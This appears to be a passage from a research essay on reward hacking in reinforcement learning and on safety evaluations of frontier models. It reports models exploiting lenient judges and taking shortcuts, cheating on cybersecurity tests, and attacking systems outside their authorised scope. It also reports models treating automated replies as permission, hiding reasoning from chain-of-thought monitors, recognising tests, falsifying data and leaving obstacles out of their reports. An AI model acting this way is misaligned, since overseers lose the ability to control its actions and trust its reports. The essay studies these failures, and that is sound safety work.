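Suppose 2% of a model's answers are a single brace and the judge accepts 60% of those. At 256 answers per step, the model gets about 3.1 undeserved rewards from the brace each step. If 4% of its answers use another pattern that the judge accepts only 10% of the time, the model gets about 1.0 from that pattern. The brace should become the dominant answer first, although the model starts out producing the other pattern twice as often.

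In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's own tendency alone in only 2. Exposure also predicted the replacement in three of the four runs where a pattern was blocked. The experimenters prepared some other models with only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six of those runs.

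The number of steps before a takeover was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as one would expect if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to establish itself. In the main runs, that number of rewards was between about 230 and 800, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

Short training can make a model look safe, as it did with the robot that had not yet found its shortcut. Before the special preparation, the exposure of all 14 patterns together was at most 0.03, even with a judge that accepted everything. At that rate, 230 rewards would take nearly 8,000 steps, but the experiments lasted 300. This estimate is rough because a pattern spreads faster once training starts to reinforce it, but it is consistent with the three control runs, in which no exploit took hold.

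After the first takeover, exposure no longer predicts well which pattern will spread next. Once most answers use the winning pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can beat the average. In several runs, a pattern that started with low exposure but a higher acceptance rate later displaced the winner. The judge's most serious error may therefore have little effect early in training and dominate later, if the model still produces the pattern that exploits it.

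Exploitation also depended on difficulty, occurring in 12 of the 21 prepared main runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. GRPO as used here divides each answer's lead over the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer gets a boost of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. A successful trick therefore counts for much more on a problem that the model can't solve. The puzzle penalty is likewise weaker on hard problems, because there, too, honest successes pull an exploit below the group average.

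### How training settings change the timing

*Countdown-Code* isolates the effect of the starting model. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the puzzle, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Most of these models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, although Llama-3.1-8B never did. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it hardly cheated during the same reinforcement learning. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than it did with any penalty.

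Another experiment varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. In one small Llama model, shares of 5%, 10% and 20% all led to cheating on about 80% of puzzles, and a larger share only made the model reach that rate sooner. In two small Qwen models, the 5% share also led to a lower final rate of cheating. So one model may only need more training to learn a rare exploit, while another never uses it as often.

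Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole. They recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the answers used the loophole. When training settings varied, the starting rate of hacking was not enough to predict onset, and a model that hacked more often at the start could still reach onset later. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers the model wrote per problem. It differed even between runs with identical settings.

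This doesn't contradict the results on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, where all the settings were the same, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings. Exposure also explains one of the differences between runs. In SimHack's experiments, hacking tended to start earlier when the model wrote more answers per problem. With 64 answers instead of 16, the model produces four times as many per step, so it should collect undeserved rewards four times as fast. But hacking might not start any earlier if we count answers rather than steps, so whether this setting makes optimization "stronger" depends on which of the two we count.

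In these runs, training on easy problems before harder ones, as many developers do, made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few honest solutions are left to compete with the exploit.

They built a simulator to predict onset without a full training run. For every problem, it tracks the chances that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. At each step it samples answers using these chances, then updates the chances based on which answers earned more reward than their group's average. Reinforcing a hack on one problem can also raise the chance of hacking on others, by amounts the simulator learns from a few real runs.

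After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the typical onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new settings with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%. Both figures are probably too low because they include a setting with a lower learning rate, where both errors were exactly zero. Most likely, no run in that setting reached the onset before training ended, and the experimenters recorded the last step instead. Without that setting, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

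They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems. In real training, onset came 97% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the models were slightly better at solving problems honestly before that point. These runs applied no penalty and rewarded a successful hack as much as a correct program, so they show how fast an exploit spreads when nothing discourages it. Reordering the problems also leaves the loophole open, so a model that trains for long enough may still come to rely on it.

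## Observations: frontier models and the limits they are given

The penalty experiments mostly used small models, and the trainers knew exactly what they had penalized. Frontier models, the most capable that AI companies build, undergo much more training. Public reports show no consistent rise in how often they break limits from one generation to the next, although we might expect one if strong optimization makes models less cautious. Some violations become more common and others rarer, and companies disclose too little about training to tie either change to a penalty.

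### Two models with the same base

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) makes the closest comparison. It gives language-model agents multi-step work, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, in an environment that also offers shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Fixed rules flag the runs that take a shortcut. Two of the 13 models tested, both from DeepSeek, share an architecture and pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

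Everything after pretraining differs between the two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, but trained V3 mainly on example answers to imitate. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning and lacked V3's examples. Either difference could have caused the gap, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Neither model is known to have been trained with a penalty on shortcuts, so even a cleaner comparison would show only how reinforcement learning affects reward hacking, not whether a penalty generalizes.

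The smallest rates are hard to reconcile with the stated sample sizes. Each model attempted ten instances per family, which gives at most 60 scored steps, so a single shortcut would produce a rate of at least about 1.7%. Yet V3's reported rates for the four families are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The gap between the models is probably too large for this to change the comparison, but the exact figures are somewhat doubtful.

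### Capability does not predict the rate

The next table shows seven of the 13 models, ordered by how many tasks they solved. The harder tasks had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve without them.

| Model | Tasks solved | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
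| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more tasks than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and took fewer shortcuts.

Thaman finds a clearer pattern within companies. At all four, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates than those with a broader mix of training. This fits the hypothesis better than a ranking by capability does, but the grouping is partly a judgment, because companies don't publish how much of each kind of training a model received.

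Every model took more shortcuts on the harder tasks, where a successful honest run typically needed 23 tool calls instead of 12, though the increase was not statistically significant for either of the two Claude 4.5 models alone. The puzzle penalty in *Countdown-Code* was likewise weakest where honest success was rare. But the models had no extra training between the standard and harder tasks, so the increase in shortcuts reflects difficulty, not optimization strength.

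Shortcut rates also depend on opportunity. When Thaman tightened the environment by restricting file access and verifying each step, shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% on average, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. Longer tasks raise the share of runs that contain a shortcut, even if the agent is no more likely to take one at any given step. If an agent took a shortcut at 2% of steps, about 4% of two-step runs and 10% of five-step runs would contain one.

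### Evaluators disagree about the same model

Many of Thaman's shortcuts broke no explicit rule, because the instructions did not cover integrity. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, instead examined cybersecurity tests with a defined scope and stated prohibitions. All five models tried to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for its GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for its GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for its Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which covers the rates of the other two OpenAI models.

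AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its models, including their alignment training, and not just on capability. It does not identify which techniques matter. Its automated monitor may miss some attempts, so the measured cheating rates are lower bounds. More capable models may also get better at cheating undetected.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse in a June report by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same agent setup. It cautions that prompts and task wording can influence such rates, which may be why Sol stood out in METR's tests but not in the other evaluator's.

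Cheating also distorts capability measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depends on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
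| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The scoring rule alone could change this model's estimated time horizon by a factor of more than 20, so a graph of cheating against time horizon would be of little use for testing the hypothesis.

### A disclosed penalty and a more capable successor

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was much more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run of an AISI test, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Attacking the network was the assigned task, so the test measures capability, not rule-breaking.

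OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, makes the rare disclosure that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they arise in other tasks. OpenAI then tested whether this training carried over to an unfamiliar situation by giving models extremely hard hacking problems with a decoy nearby that they were not authorized to attack. The table compares the two models on this test and several others.

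| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Defied an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misbehavior flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Violations fell on all five measures as capability rose. OpenAI built the tests of warnings and blocked actions after Astra's training ended, so the model could not have trained on them. These results are the best evidence in the public documents discussed here that caution can generalize to new situations in a highly capable model.

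These results don't show that the penalty made Astra leave the decoy alone. OpenAI also changed the mix of pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning, and it taught Astra to apply the company's behavioral guidelines to many examples. The system card does not give the size of the penalty, list the actions it covered or report whether Sol's training included it. If Sol had the same penalty, something else must explain Astra's behavior. A fair test would need a version of Astra trained equally hard without the penalty, and OpenAI reports no such model.

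The decoy test also covers a hazard that OpenAI already had in mind. The company created it after a public incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target the test, but a hazard the company already knew about is still a poor substitute for one that nobody has thought of.

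### Fewer violations, or fewer visible ones

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehavior. But METR warned in June that if later models misbehaved far less, they might have learned to evade detection.

Parts of the system card support this concern. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks and had a monitor judge each model's behavior, relying on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. But OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the decline may come from misbehavior the monitor could no longer detect. This problem doesn't affect the decoy result in the same way, because an attack on the decoy is an observable action.

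Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test more often than Sol's did, in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given its high awareness of being evaluated and the short time available for testing.

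### One violation that became more common

AISI found an increase, whereas OpenAI had found declines in its own tests. AISI gave models difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The models could not reach any real system, and the classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

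Considered alongside the decoy test, this looks like circumvention. Attacks on infrastructure near the task, which OpenAI had recently investigated, disappeared, while attacks on more distant targets became almost five times as common. A penalty that taught Astra to avoid only the first kind of attack would produce this pattern.

Greater skill could also produce this gap, because the rates count only completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If Sol completed 21% of its attempts and Astra 97%, the rates would be 6.3% and 29.2%, even if the models were equally cautious. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often in general, so skill may not explain the whole gap.

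Astra showed this behavior much less often when the instructions stated the limit more clearly. The system card reports results from AISI in which Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The first rate is 12%, well below the 29.2% reported later, possibly because AISI had changed the test in between.) Naming a hazard in the instructions is different from penalizing it in training, but here too the protection was much stronger for the named hazard.

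Astra often asked for permission before acting, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received only automated replies, and sometimes treated them as approval. It had apparently learned to ask for permission without reliably learning to wait for it. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, which AISI regards as the main limitation of its results. A model that attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake would be less dangerous than these rates suggest.

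Raw counts from a real incident are even harder to compare. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and later found unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI notes that AISI had enabled live internet access and disabled Sol's classifiers, and that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. The models could not have taken any of these actions offline. Calculating a rate for each model would also require knowing how many runs it made.

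### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. The model also showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor.

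Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. This is close to the mechanism behind the hypothesis, since training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks also rewards it for getting past obstacles, including limits. But OpenAI gave no violation rates and did not say that training for persistence had caused the problem.

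According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behavior. Violation rates before and after that training would be more informative than the DeepSeek comparison, because both versions would share the same earlier training.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which resembles one of GPT-6.1's faults, and it showed more signs of recognizing tests. thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and the standard the models need to meet rises.

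Anyone who compared only the released models would see little change from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 and miss the worse model between them. Companies release models that pass their safety tests, so violation rates can stay low among released models even if harder training makes violations more common among all the models they train. Outside evaluators introduce the opposite bias when they build tests around failures that have already occurred, as AISI did for its simulated attacks. Even independent reports may depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.
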